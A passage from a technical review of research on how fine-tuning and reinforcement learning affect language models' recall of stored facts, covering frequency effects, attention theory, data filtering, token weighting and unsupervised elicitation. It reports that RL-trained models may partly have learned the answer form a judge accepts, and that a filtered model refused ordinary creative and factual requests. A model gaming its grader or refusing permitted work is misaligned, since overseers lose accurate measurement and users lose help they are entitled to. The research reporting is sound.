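| Similar frequencies | 35.2% | 47.0% | 51.9% |
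| All answers equally frequent in training | 35.2% | 42.8% | 43.6% |
| No answers in common | 19.5% | 27.0% | 18.0% |

The first two rows use the same test facts, so the 8.3-point difference between the tuned models comes from the choice of training data. Most of the gain in the first row came from types of fact whose answers had similar frequencies in training and test, which suggests that some of the gain reflects better guessing rather than better recall. In the last row, fine-tuning made the model worse.

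After training on equally frequent answers, the model named ten rare places about six times as often as before, but its accuracy when naming them fell from 47.9% to 14.4%. Correct answers naming these places therefore rose by about 80%, while wrong ones rose roughly tenfold. The model named ten common cities almost a third less often, and its accuracy when naming them rose from 41.2% to 68.5%, presumably because it now named them only when it had strong evidence.

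When the training and test answers to birthplace questions did not overlap, the tuned model missed 60 of the 63 questions that the pretrained model had answered correctly. In 59 of those 60 cases, it gave a place from the training answers instead. But fine-tuning on well-matched data corrected 115 wrong locations. In 90 of these cases, the pretrained model had already named the correct country, so tuning mostly taught it to answer with a city.

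To improve recall, Kazemi and colleagues mixed 15 pretraining examples into the fine-tuning data for every factual question and averaged the tuned model's scores with those of the pretrained model given worked examples. Together, these changes raised average accuracy over the three tests from 37.8% with plain fine-tuning to 42.4%. Worked examples alone reached 38.9%. The result with averaging does not prove that the tuned model still had the lost facts, since the pretrained model may have supplied them.

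### How poorly stored facts teach a model to ignore the subject

In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) proved that fine-tuning can suppress facts even when every training example states a true fact that appeared in pretraining. Their proof is for a transformer with one attention layer and no feed-forward layer. In pretraining, the model reads a subject $s$ and a relation $r$, such as a person and "occupation", and predicts the answer $a$. In fine-tuning, a new token $p$ replaces $r$ to represent the unfamiliar form of a question.

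Every token $t$ has a fixed vector $\phi(t)$ of length one, perpendicular to all the others. The matrix $W_V$ determines how much each token raises the score of each possible answer. If the model gives the subject an attention weight of $\alpha$, and the question token the remaining $1-\alpha$, the scores of all answers are

$$z = \alpha\, W_V\phi(s) + (1-\alpha)\, W_V\phi(p).$$

The *salience* of a fact is the score that the subject alone gives to the right answer,

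$$S(s,r,a) = \phi(a)^\top W_V\,\phi(s).$$

Ghosal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, salience grows at least in proportion to how often the fact appeared in pretraining.

Suppose the question token favours a generic answer, such as "actor" for any question about occupations, by $d$ points over the right one. If the subject adds nothing to the score of "actor", the right answer wins only if

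$$\alpha S > (1-\alpha)\,d.$$

If two botanists' occupations have saliences of 8 and 3, and $d$ is 2, the model answers both questions correctly with equal attention ($\alpha = 0.5$). If $\alpha$ drops to 0.3, the correct answer still outscores the wrong one by 2.4 to 1.4 for the better-known botanist. For the other, the correct answer scores only 0.9 against 1.4, so the model answers "actor". The model still stores both facts, because $W_V$ has not changed, but it uses only one of them.

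Fine-tuning changes $\alpha$ through the attention matrix $W_{KQ}$, which gives the subject an attention score of $u_s = \phi(s)^\top W_{KQ}\phi(p)$ and the question token a score of $u_p = \phi(p)^\top W_{KQ}\phi(p)$. Softmax turns these into

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,u_p-u_s}}.$$

Let $f$ be the model's output probabilities, so that the loss is $L = -\log f_a$. The scores that would lower the loss fastest change in the direction $\phi(a)-f$, towards the right answer and away from the current prediction. By the chain rule, the benefit of giving the subject more attention is

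$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha} = \underbrace{(\phi(a)-f)^\top W_V\phi(s)}_{s_{\text{rel}}} - \underbrace{(\phi(a)-f)^\top W_V\phi(p)}_{p_{\text{rel}}}.$$

The derivative of $\alpha$ is $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ with respect to $u_s$, and the negative of this with respect to $u_p$. The update to the attention matrix is therefore proportional to

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{KQ}} = \alpha(1-\alpha)\,(s_{\text{rel}}-p_{\text{rel}})\left(\phi(s)\phi(p)^\top - \phi(p)\phi(p)^\top\right).$$

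If the subject points to the right answer less strongly than the question token does, $s_{\text{rel}}-p_{\text{rel}}$ is negative, and the update lowers $u_s$ and raises $u_p$. Because $u_p$ affects every question that contains the same token, while $u_s$ affects only one subject, one example can reduce the model's attention to all other subjects in those questions.

An obscure actor's name might give "actor" 1 point (a salience of 1), while the question token gives it 2. With equal attention, "actor" scores 1.5. If the only alternative is "politician", with a score of 0, the model gives "actor" a probability of 0.82. The remaining error is 0.18, so $s_{\text{rel}}-p_{\text{rel}}$ is 0.18 × (1 − 2) = −0.18, and the model learns to attend less to names. For a famous actor with a salience of 6, the probability is 0.982 and the difference is 0.018 × (6 − 2) = 0.07, so the model learns to attend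 slightly more to names. In this example, it takes two or three famous actors to offset one obscure one.

During the same training, the question token comes to score "actor" higher than other answers. Each example changes the answer scores of the tokens it contains. A subject's scores therefore change only when that subject appears, while the question token's scores change with every example of its type. As a result, the question token's scores come to reflect how often each answer occurs. This effect is a simple version of Frequency Shock, and attention determines how much influence those frequencies have.

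### The same answers with famous and obscure subjects

Ghosal and colleagues tested this explanation while controlling for answer frequency. They took questions about countries, sports and occupations from PopQA, a set of questions about popular and obscure subjects. For training, they kept only questions whose answers were "USA", "soccer" or "actor", and divided these by the subject's popularity. The test used only questions with other answers, so a model that had learned only the three common answers would fail.

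The model scored 44.5% after training on popular subjects and 37.4% after training on unpopular ones. The gap was small for the most popular fifth of the test questions and wider for less popular ones, as expected if a loss of attention harms weakly stored facts first. Both scores were well above the untuned model's 20.1% without worked examples.

On larger question sets, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B lost 5–10% of accuracy after training on the less-known half of the data, according to the paper's abstract. Its introduction gives gaps of 7% on MMLU history questions, 6% on PopQA and 4% on EntityQuestions, the dataset Gekhman and colleagues used. On the history questions, Llama scored 61.4% after training on the better-known half, 55.6% after the less-known half and 58.8% after both halves. On the two short-answer datasets, training on a random half worked almost as well as training on the best-known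 half, which fits the prediction that popular subjects counteract the effect of obscure ones.

The team chose training settings separately for each dataset and used early stopping, so stopping at the right time does not remove the whole difference. Consistent with this, Gekhman and colleagues found that unknown facts in a mixture did little harm at peak performance, but a model trained only on unknown facts was already six points behind one trained on the natural mixture.

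Llama's attention to the subject was also lower after training on unpopular subjects, except in the first few layers. But Zucchet and colleagues saw almost no change in attention when they trained a small model on new people. Their model read biographies throughout, so it did not have to learn a new form of question. In Ghosal and colleagues' theory, the imbalance arises during that learning. Neither result shows what caused the wrong answers in a large model. Researchers could test this directly by restoring the base model's attention weights in the tuned model and checking whether the lost answers return.

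### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later work supports the main findings but does not establish the mechanism behind them. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that once a model has learned a new fact, the words of that fact's answer become more probable even in irrelevant contexts. This resembles Frequency Shock, although here a single new fact is enough to make an answer too probable.

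Several findings confirm that models learn unfamiliar facts slowly. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 800 medical terms and their codes in a standard catalogue, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. Before fine-tuning, the model gave 2.8% of the codes correctly under greedy decoding. They counted the model as having *latent knowledge* of a code if at least one of 50 sampled answers was right.

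The model took an average of 2.9 passes to learn codes it had latent knowledge of, and 11.4 to learn the others. By the end of 20 passes, it had learned 98.4% of the first group and 69.7% of the second. After adjusting for how often terms and codes appear in medical sources, the team estimated a hazard ratio of 2.6 (2.72 in their results table). This means that in a given pass, the model was about 2.6 times as likely to learn a code it did not yet give correctly if it had latent knowledge of that code. The ratio changed during training, so this figure is an average.

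Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi call latent knowledge the strongest predictor, but that ranking depends on the units. The ratio for latent knowledge compares having it with having none, while the ratio of 2.42 for the number of disease annotations is for an increase of one standard deviation. An increase of two standard deviations would give a ratio of 5.9.

A second experiment trained the model on 400 codes for genes' functions and tested it on others. At least once during training, the model gave the right answer for 5.8% of the 379 held-out codes it had previously got wrong, more often when it had latent knowledge of them. This figure includes codes that it got right after one pass and wrong after the next. A model can hardly work out an arbitrary seven-digit code from other codes, so most of these answers probably came from pretraining. Training therefore brought out very few unused facts.

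A model may never learn some of its training examples. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, tested models on their own training data after the loss had stopped falling. They rewrote each example as a multiple-choice question and called it unlearned if the model chose wrongly in all five attempts. On average, 15.3% of the examples in ten datasets were unlearned. The share the models could not reproduce was probably higher, because recognising an answer is easier than producing it.

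Xue and colleagues attribute these failures to five causes:

- the base model lacks knowledge that the example requires;
- the base model confidently holds a different answer;
- other training examples contradict the example;
- later training overwrites it;
- training ends before the model has learned a rare or complex pattern.

To address the first cause, they collected about 20 documents on each unfamiliar subject, continued pretraining on a mix of these and general text, and then repeated SFT. Accuracy on medical, legal and financial questions rose by 9.4–14.1%, whereas more passes of SFT helped only slightly. Their remedies for the other causes produced gains of about 1 to 3 points.

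The team inferred that the base models lacked the knowledge only from their failed attempts to answer, and the large gain does not prove it. The new documents might have made stored facts easier to recall, as Allen-Zhu and Li's varied biographies did, or they might have directly supplied answers to the test questions.

### Keeping only claims the model can recall

If unfamiliar facts do harm, one remedy is to remove them from the training data. Discarding a whole example is wasteful when only one of its sentences is unfamiliar, so *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler et al., 2026) compared methods that change the answers instead. It used 3,468 prompts and human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. Most of the experiments used Qwen3-4B-Base.

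FLAME (2024) replaces the written answer with one sampled from the base model whenever a prompt asks for factual knowledge. The sampled answer should stay closer to what the model knows, but it may contain the model's errors. UNIT$_{cut}$ (2025) keeps the written answer but removes claims to which the base model assigns a low probability. This probability can depend on a claim's wording as well as its content. Becker and colleagues added two methods. Evidence Rewrite checks the base model's own answers against Wikipedia and keeps the supported claims. Recall Rewrite uses questions to test every claim in the written answer.

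Recall Rewrite has five steps:

1. A stronger model, GPT-5 mini, splits each answer into separate claims and marks those that require knowledge. About 62% of the 64,301 claims did.
2. For each of these, GPT-5 mini writes five questions that make sense without the original prompt.
3. The base model answers each question twice, and GPT-5 mini judges whether each answer supports the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated.
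4. The claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions receive a supporting answer and at most two receive a contradicting one.
5. GPT-5 mini rewrites the answer without the unknown claims. If too little remains, it replaces the answer with a refusal.

For Qwen, 79.4% of the claims that required knowledge passed the test, and 302 answers became refusals. Processing the whole dataset cost about $44.

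One of the written answers stated that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. Recall Rewrite removed this claim because all ten of the base model's answers gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy. One of those ten answers also gave ordinary matter's share as about 5%, which makes dark matter 27/32, or about 84%, of all matter. The model had the numbers needed to derive the removed claim, but did not produce the claim when asked.

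Recall Rewrite tests whether the base model recalls a claim, so it can remove facts that the model encodes but does not recall. Badly written questions can also make it remove claims that the model does recall. All five questions about when Warsaw became the capital of Poland-Lithuania also asked for the name of the city. Nine of the ten answers gave the right year, but three named the wrong city, so the claim was removed. At least six of the ten answers supported the claim in 4.8% of removals, and no answer contradicted it in 19.2%. The threshold is lenient enough to keep many claims that the model recalls only some of the time, which is useful because such facts were the best training data in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments.

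### Fewer false claims and fewer true ones

Becker and colleagues asked the tuned models to describe 500 subjects from WildHalu, about half of which have no Wikipedia page, and to write biographies of 500 people who have one. They then ran every claim through an automatic fact-checker. The table shows the number of supported claims and their share of the claims the checker could judge.

| Training answers | WildHalu: supported | Share | Refusals | Biographies: supported | Share | Refusals |
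|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 8,059 | 76.6% | 2 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 4 |
| FLAME | 7,882 | 73.0% | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% | 6 |
| UNIT$_{cut}$ | 8,111 | 81.2% | 0 | 5,043 | 45.1% | 3 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 7,842 | 80.1% | 1 | 3,663 | 42.3% | 6 |
| Recall Rewrite | 6,157 | 84.2% | 55 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 252 |

Recall Rewrite raised the share of supported claims the most, but it reduced their number by 24% on WildHalu and by half in the biographies. The share rose because false claims fell even more, by about 53% and 78%. The method therefore reduces guessing more than it increases the use of knowledge. UNIT$_{cut}$ removed about a quarter of the false claims on WildHalu and a third in the biographies, while the number of supported claims stayed almost the same. This makes it the better choice for users who want as much correct information as possible.

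Refusals account for part of the change. Recall Rewrite refused to write 252 biographies. The model trained on the original answers attempted 248 of these, but in 224 of them fewer than 40% of its claims were true, so most of the refusals were sensible. However, Recall Rewrite also refused to describe Lovenox, a blood-thinning drug, although the other model made 21 claims about it, all correct. In an instruction-following test, Recall Rewrite refused 30 of 541 prompts, many of them requests for jokes, poems or other creative writing.

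When both models answered, the one trained with Recall Rewrite still made fewer true claims than the one trained on the original answers, averaging 13.8 per answer on WildHalu compared with 17.1. It also made fewer false claims, 2.6 compared with 4.5. In some individual cases it showed better recall. When asked about Monocle3, it correctly described software for analysing gene activity in single cells, whereas the model trained on the original answers described a made-up brain implant. Both started from the same base model, which probably had this knowledge already. But such gains were too rare to raise the total number of true claims.

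To check that the choice of claims caused the improvement, the team varied the share of known claims among the training claims that required knowledge, while keeping the prompts and the number of refusals the same. When all of these claims were known, 84.7% of the tuned model's claims on WildHalu were supported, compared with 78.7% when half were known and 79.0% when none were.

This confirms that unfamiliar facts in ordinary instruction data are harmful, but it does not confirm Gekhman and colleagues' linear relationship, since going from half to all unknown claims made no difference. The model trained with only known claims refused 214 biographies, compared with 13 for the model trained with half known claims and 4 for the model trained with none, although all three had trained on 302 refusals. A model may learn when to refuse only if the rest of its training data does not reward it for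 stating facts it cannot recall. The answers with fewer known claims were also shorter, and the experiment did not control for length.

Recall Rewrite produced the same trade-off when the starting model was OLMo 3 7B. On WildHalu, the share of claims that were supported rose from 77.9% to 82.7%, but the number of supported claims fell from 7,830 to 6,730.

### Weighting tokens by the base model's probabilities

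A gentler alternative leaves the training answers unchanged and makes unfamiliar parts count for less. Reinforcement learning avoids written answers altogether, but Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026), in *PriFT*, keep them and give each token a weight from a frozen copy of the model as it was before fine-tuning. The simplest version, PriFT-prob, lowers the loss

$$L = -\sum_t \pi_0(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

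where $\pi_0$ is the frozen model, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $x$ is the prompt and $y_t$ is the target token at position $t$. If the frozen model gives one target token a probability of 0.5 and another 0.01, the first counts 50 times as much.

An earlier method, DFT, uses the same formula but computes the weights from the model as it trains. This creates a feedback loop: likely tokens get large weights, which make them more likely and increase their weights further, while unlikely tokens count for less and less. Fixed weights prevent this and require only one extra pass through the data, which developers can run before training.

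PriFT-prob has the drawback of favouring easy tokens. A word such as "the" may have a probability of 0.98, while even the most likely name in a factual answer may have only 0.4. PriFT-mass therefore adds up the probabilities of all tokens that are no more likely than the target,

$$u_t = \sum_{v:\,\pi_0(v)\le \pi_0(y_t)} \pi_0(v),$$

and trains on the target only if this sum is at least 0.5. Suppose the frozen model gives three cities probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. The second city has a sum of 0.6 and stays in the training data, while the third has a sum of 0.25 and drops out. The most likely token always has a sum of 1, however uncertain the model is.

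Wang and colleagues mainly tested mathematics and programming. The table gives results on five sets of mathematics problems after training on 100,000 worked solutions, with 16 sampled answers per problem.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: average accuracy | Solved at least once | Qwen3-8B-Base: average accuracy | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0% | 64.1% | 29.9% | 66.4% |
| Standard SFT | 23.5% | 55.5% | 23.2% | 55.0% |
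| DFT | 35.9% | 53.9% | 36.4% | 57.4% |
| PriFT-prob | 39.7% | 68.6% | 36.7% | 63.8% |
| PriFT-mass | 40.7% | 69.6% | 39.2% | 65.6% |

Standard SFT reduced the share of problems that both models solved at least once in 16 attempts, measured separately for each model. With PriFT-mass, Qwen3's average accuracy rose by nine points while this share stayed almost the same. Qwen3 became more reliable on problems it could already solve some of the time, which is consistent with better use of an existing skill.

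The evidence for factual knowledge is weaker. In a small experiment, the team trained LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 medical questions and averaged its accuracy over three medical tests. The model scored 31.4% before this training, 33.4% after standard SFT, and 35.8% after SFT weighted by the frozen model's probabilities. Training only on the half of the tokens with the lowest probabilities worked almost as well as weighting (35.7%), while training only on the most probable half reduced accuracy to 30.6%, below the starting score. High-probability tokens therefore cannot be the only useful ones. Many of them may be function words and formatting, from which the model has little left to learn.

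Wang and colleagues acknowledge that important tokens in specialised subjects may start with low probabilities. PriFT-prob gives such tokens little weight, whether the base model lacks the fact or only fails to recall it. The method may therefore protect what a model already recalls without teaching it to recall more.

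## Training a model on its own answers

SFT trains a model on answers that someone else wrote, including some the model would never have given. Developers can instead collect the model's own answers to each question, check them, and train the model on those that pass. The model then trains only on answers it can already produce at least occasionally, so this method should favour knowledge the model has over knowledge it lacks.

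To compare the two, treat the answer to a question as a single choice among candidates. Each candidate has a score, softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the right answer has score $z$ and probability $p$. SFT raises $\log p$. Reinforcement learning (RL), with a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for any other, raises the expected reward, which is $p$ itself. The two methods push the right answer's score upwards with strengths of

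$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z} = 1-p \;\;\text{(SFT)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\partial p}{\partial z} = p(1-p)\;\;\text{(RL)}.$$

For an answer with a probability of 0.01, the strength of the update is 0.99 in SFT and 0.0099 in RL. SFT therefore updates the model most strongly on the facts it knows least, while RL barely updates it on them. Training on such facts did the most harm in Gekhman and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments.

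### One training step on one question

Most of the work described here uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model samples a group of answers to a question, and a checker gives each answer a reward $r_i$. GRPO then compares each reward with the group's mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $s$ to get the answer's advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}.$$

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage become less likely.

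Suppose a model samples five answers to the question about the Boardwalk club, and only one is Oasis. The mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so Oasis gets an advantage of (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = 2 and each wrong answer gets −0.5. With a step size of 1, a candidate's score changes by the sum of its advantages divided by five.

| Answer | Probability before | Times sampled | Change in score | Probability after |
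|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Smiths | 40% | 2 | −0.2 | 35% |
| Happy Mondays | 20% | 1 | −0.1 | 19% |
| The Stone Roses | 20% | 1 | −0.1 | 19% |
| Oasis | 10% | 1 | +0.4 | 16% |
| All others | 10% | 0 | 0 | 11% |

Greedy decoding would still name The Smiths, but the chance that the next five samples include Oasis rises from 41% to 58%, so later steps are more likely to have a correct answer to reinforce. If all five answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This happens 95% of the time when the right answer has a probability of 0.01. In a real model, each step changes weights that other questions also use, so training on one fact can affect the recall of another.

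### Four methods on the same questions

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on its own answers improves its recall of facts that are not in the training data. They used instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from three families and told them to answer with a single entity, without reasoning first. The questions came from TriviaQA, PopQA, Natural Questions (real Google searches) and SimpleQA (short questions chosen to be difficult). A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, marked each answer right or wrong, both for the training reward and for the final test.

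To keep training facts out of the test, the team searched for similar questions in the training and test sets and had the larger model judge whether they asked for the same fact. The team removed 310 of the 3,610 test questions in Natural Questions this way. A remaining test question could still share its subject or its answer with a training question, but not both its subject and its relation.

They compared RL with three other methods:

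- SFT imitates the dataset's answer.
- Rejection fine-tuning (RFT) samples five answers per question, imitates one of the correct ones, and repeats this with the updated model for up to 15 rounds.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to prefer the dataset's answer to the wrong answer that the starting model gave most often in 16 samples.

The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly with greedy decoding. "Start" is the instruction-tuned model before this training.

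| Model | Dataset | Start | SFT | RFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 63.54 | 62.35 | 65.21 | 64.40 | 69.89 |
| | Natural Questions | 30.15 | 29.45 | 36.70 | 30.48 | 46.39 |
| | PopQA | 23.52 | 29.52 | 27.75 | 24.49 | 31.44 |
| | SimpleQA | 5.43 | 5.43 | 5.52 | 5.11 | 4.74 |
| OLMo-2-7B | TriviaQA | 54.86 | 57.67 | 59.63 | 55.62 | 65.85 |
| | Natural Questions | 22.79 | 25.39 | 25.33 | 23.06 | 36.91 |
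| | PopQA | 21.07 | 25.74 | 25.93 | 21.28 | 27.48 |
| | SimpleQA | 3.56 | 3.88 | 3.65 | 3.88 | 4.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TriviaQA | 49.39 | 51.79 | 53.65 | 52.43 | 59.94 |
| | Natural Questions | 21.42 | 23.67 | 27.03 | 22.94 | 34.12 |
| | PopQA | 16.96 | 22.07 | 21.16 | 17.82 | 22.27 |
| | SimpleQA | 4.15 | 3.97 | 4.01 | 4.15 | 3.88 |

On the benchmarks other than SimpleQA, RL raised accuracy by an average of 10.1 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for RFT, 2.7 for SFT and 1.0 for DPO. The paper's headline figure of about 27% is an average relative gain that includes SimpleQA. Another RL algorithm, PPO, gave similar results on Natural Questions, and RL also raised the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model from 34.6% to 49.6%.

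The size of RL's lead over SFT is less certain. SFT quickly fitted its training answers without improving much on the test, and Ye and colleagues and Gekhman and colleagues had earlier found that the amount of SFT and the choice of facts strongly affect the result. Yang and colleagues describe how they set up RFT and DPO but give no learning rate or number of passes for SFT. SFT might have done better if it had stopped early and left out unfamiliar facts.

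### Fresh samples or negative feedback

Yang and colleagues attribute RL's advantage to the combination of training on the model's current answers and lowering the probability of wrong ones. RFT, like RL, raises the probability of right answers, but it does not lower that of wrong answers. It also collected new answers only once per round, whereas RL sampled throughout training, so the comparison does not separate the effect of negative feedback from that of fresher samples.

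In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) tested the two features separately, using PopQA questions that Qwen3-8B-Instruct got wrong in three attempts. They trained the model on facts whose subject and answer never appeared together in a large text collection, and tested it on facts whose subject and answer often did. The training and test questions also asked about different relations, so a model trained only on birthplaces, for example, would be tested on something else.

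| Training method | When the model samples new answers | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Never (uses given answers) | 0.96% |
| RFT | Once, before training | 2.40% |
| RFT | For every batch | 9.62% |
| GRPO | Once, before training | 3.37% |
| GRPO | Once per pass through the data | 7.69% |
| GRPO | Before every update | 10.1% |

RFT, which uses no negative feedback, did about as well as GRPO when it drew fresh samples for every batch. This contradicts part of Yang and colleagues' explanation and suggests that their RFT might have come closer to RL if it had collected answers more often. However, the percentages fit a test of 208 questions, in which case the two methods differed by a single answer. A test that small could have missed a moderate benefit from negative feedback.

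The experiment supports the paper's main finding, since training on facts the model had probably never seen improved its accuracy on different relations. Some of the improvement could be luck, because a model that fails three times may succeed on a fourth try without any training. But the SFT models also had another try and got only about 1% right. Even after the best training, the model failed to answer nearly 90% of the test questions, so either it still could not recall most of these facts or it had never stored them.

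### Were the answers already in the model?

Yang and colleagues tested whether RL taught new facts or brought out old ones by comparing how often the right answer appeared among many samples from the starting and trained models. On Natural Questions, the trained models needed only one or two samples to match what the starting models achieved with 16 or 32. The gap narrowed substantially by 256 samples. The starting models could therefore already produce most of the answers that RL made easy to obtain.

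Some of these answers may be lucky guesses, since a model guessing evenly among 50 cities has a 99% chance of naming the right one at least once in 256 samples. Guessing is a poor explanation for the greedy results, though, because greedy decoding permits only one answer. RL also could not have improved the greedy results just by sharpening the distribution, because making the most likely token more likely does not change which token greedy decoding chooses. Training must have changed how the model ranks tokens.

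RL changed the ranking of answers most often when the right answer was already fairly likely. For each test question that a starting model had missed with greedy decoding, the team counted right answers among 128 samples from that model. RL corrected about 52% of the failures when 9 to 16 samples were right, and about 84% when at least 65 were. It also corrected 6–13% of the failures when no samples were right. The test questions were not in the training data, so the model had received no reward for answering them.

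The team next sorted the training questions in the same way and trained separate models on equal numbers of questions from each group. Questions with no right answer in 128 samples made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone produced 83% of the gain from the full dataset. Questions with 3 to 64 right answers produced 70%, and those with at least 65 produced 31%.

These percentages add up to 184%, so they can't be shares of a single total. Models learn much of the same thing from each group, so training on one gives most of the benefit of training on another. The comparison lacks a random sample of the same size, which would show whether the hardest questions are especially useful or whether almost any sample without the easiest ones would work as well.

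It is also odd that they work so well. The model passed through the data eight times and sampled five answers per question each time, for a total of 40 samples per question. An answer with a probability of 1 in 200 has an 18% chance of appearing at least once in 40 samples if its probability stays the same. Yang and colleagues explain that rare right answers turn up, earn a reward and become more common, and the average reward did rise steadily from almost nothing. But for many questions, training on other questions must have raised the right answer's probability before the model ever sampled it. That training could have improved recall in general, or it could have taught the model what kind of answer the judge accepts.

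### Learning what counts as an answer

A model can have learned a fact and still state it in a form that the judge rejects. For example, the judge is instructed to mark an answer wrong if it names only one of Barack Obama's two daughters, but the models are instructed to answer with a single entity. A model that follows its instructions would fail such a question in all 128 samples, and could pass it by learning to give longer answers.

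Yang and colleagues' own check of the judge suggests that the form of an answer matters. People marked 100 answers from before RL and 100 from after it, drawn from two models and two datasets. The judge accepted 45 of the first group and 59 of the second, a gain of 14, while people accepted 56 and 64, a gain of 8. The judge never accepted an answer that people rejected, which Yang and colleagues take as evidence that the models did not learn to fool it. However, it wrongly rejected 11 correct answers before RL and 5 afterwards, so almost half of the apparent gain in this sample came from correct answers becoming easier for the judge to recognise. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, and a gain of 8 in 100 could be chance.

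After RL, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 34.1% on Natural Questions, while the model ten times its size scored 34.6% without RL. The larger model probably knows many more of these facts, so its low score may partly reflect how it answers.

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, measured form and content separately. They used RL on TriviaQA to train GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. Exact matches with the reference answer rose from 36.5% to 63.6%, a gain of 27.1 percentage points. They also used a more lenient score, which allowed extra words and was applied after another model had extracted the answer from the response. This score rose by 9.9 points, from 60.1% to 70.0%. About 17 of the 27 points therefore came from giving the answer in the expected form. The reward encouraged this by giving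 only half credit for a right answer with extra words. On Natural Questions, which the model was not trained on, the lenient score rose by 4.2 points.

Their results also support Zhang and colleagues' finding about fresh samples. Training the model to imitate a fixed set of its own correct responses raised the lenient TriviaQA score by only 3.7 points. Training it to imitate the dataset's bare answers lowered recall to about 26%, compared with 45.2% for the untrained model answering without reasoning, although the scoring differed slightly.

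Two other results from Yang and colleagues make it unlikely that RL taught only the conventions of one dataset. Models that trained on one dataset also improved on the others, except SimpleQA. And when the team rewarded only exact matches on Natural Questions, which should teach that dataset's wording effectively, accuracy rose by 1.4 to 3.7 points. They attribute the small gain to scarce rewards. These results don't rule out that RL taught more general habits, such as giving a complete answer, which would carry over between datasets that have the same judge.

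On PopQA, SFT gained an average of 5.3 points, close to RL's 6.5. Qwen scored 22.07% after SFT and 22.27% after RL. PopQA's questions come from a small number of templates, and the team randomly split a single collection into training and test sets, so a model can learn from the training answers which kinds of answer are common in the test. Kazemi and colleagues found that SFT gains the most under these conditions, partly through better guessing. RL could benefit from the same patterns, so the PopQA results are weak evidence that RL improves recall more than SFT does.

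RL changed SimpleQA scores by less than one point. Yang and colleagues say the models gave too few right answers for RL to reinforce. But the hardest questions from the other datasets began with even fewer right answers and still produced large gains. Scarce rewards also can't explain why models that had trained successfully on another dataset failed to improve on SimpleQA. The models may lack most of the facts SimpleQA tests, in which case no elicitation method would help.

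RL therefore seems to improve recall, but by less than the scores from a single judge suggest. These experiments also began with instruction-tuned models, so they cannot show where the gap came from. RL might have enabled the model to recall facts that the base model never could, or it might have restored answers that instruction tuning had suppressed. Testing the original base models on the repaired questions, with worked examples in the prompt, would help distinguish these explanations.

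### Training without any right answers

RL still needs a checker that knows the right answer. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, removed this requirement with a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It gives a base model a set of claims, searches for the true-or-false labels that fit together best according to the model, and then fine-tunes the model on those labels. For a set $D$ of claims $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the search tries to maximise

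$$U(D) = \alpha\sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big) - I(D).$$

The sum measures how well the model predicts each label given all the other labelled claims. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to a maths problem as true, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

In one example, two claims compare lying with honesty, one calling honesty more harmless and the other calling lying more harmless. Another two compare cheating on software tests with writing correct code, again in both orders. If the labels favour honesty and correct code, they share a common idea, and the model might predict each label with a probability of 0.9. If they favour honesty and cheating, the probability might be only 0.4. With $\alpha$ at its usual starting value of 50, the first set of labels scores −21 and the second −183.

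Labelling all four claims true would also be easy to predict. If the model gave each label a probability of 0.95, the score would be −10 before the penalty. Counting each of the two contradictory pairs in both orders lowers this only to −14, still better than the sensible labels. The search therefore has to remove contradictions directly as well as penalise them:

1. It starts with a few claims, usually eight, and labels them at random.
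2. It picks another claim, or one that it has already labelled, and gives it the label that the model finds most likely after reading the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, it tries the consistent labels for the two claims and keeps the pair with the best score.
4. It accepts the change if $U$ rises. If $U$ falls by $\delta$, it accepts the change with probability $e^{-\delta/T}$, where the temperature $T$ starts at 10 and decreases over time.

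Accepting some worse scores helps the search recover from a bad start. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

### Results against correct and human labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on Llama 3.1 base models, using the 8-billion-parameter model for the maths task and the 70-billion-parameter model for the others. The tasks were to judge whether solutions to school maths problems were correct (GSM8K), whether answers to questions were true (TruthfulQA), which of two chatbot responses was better (Alpaca), and which of two blog posts a man had written. The table shows test accuracy after training on labels from different sources.

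| Task | Dataset's labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths solutions | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Chatbot responses | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Author's gender | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

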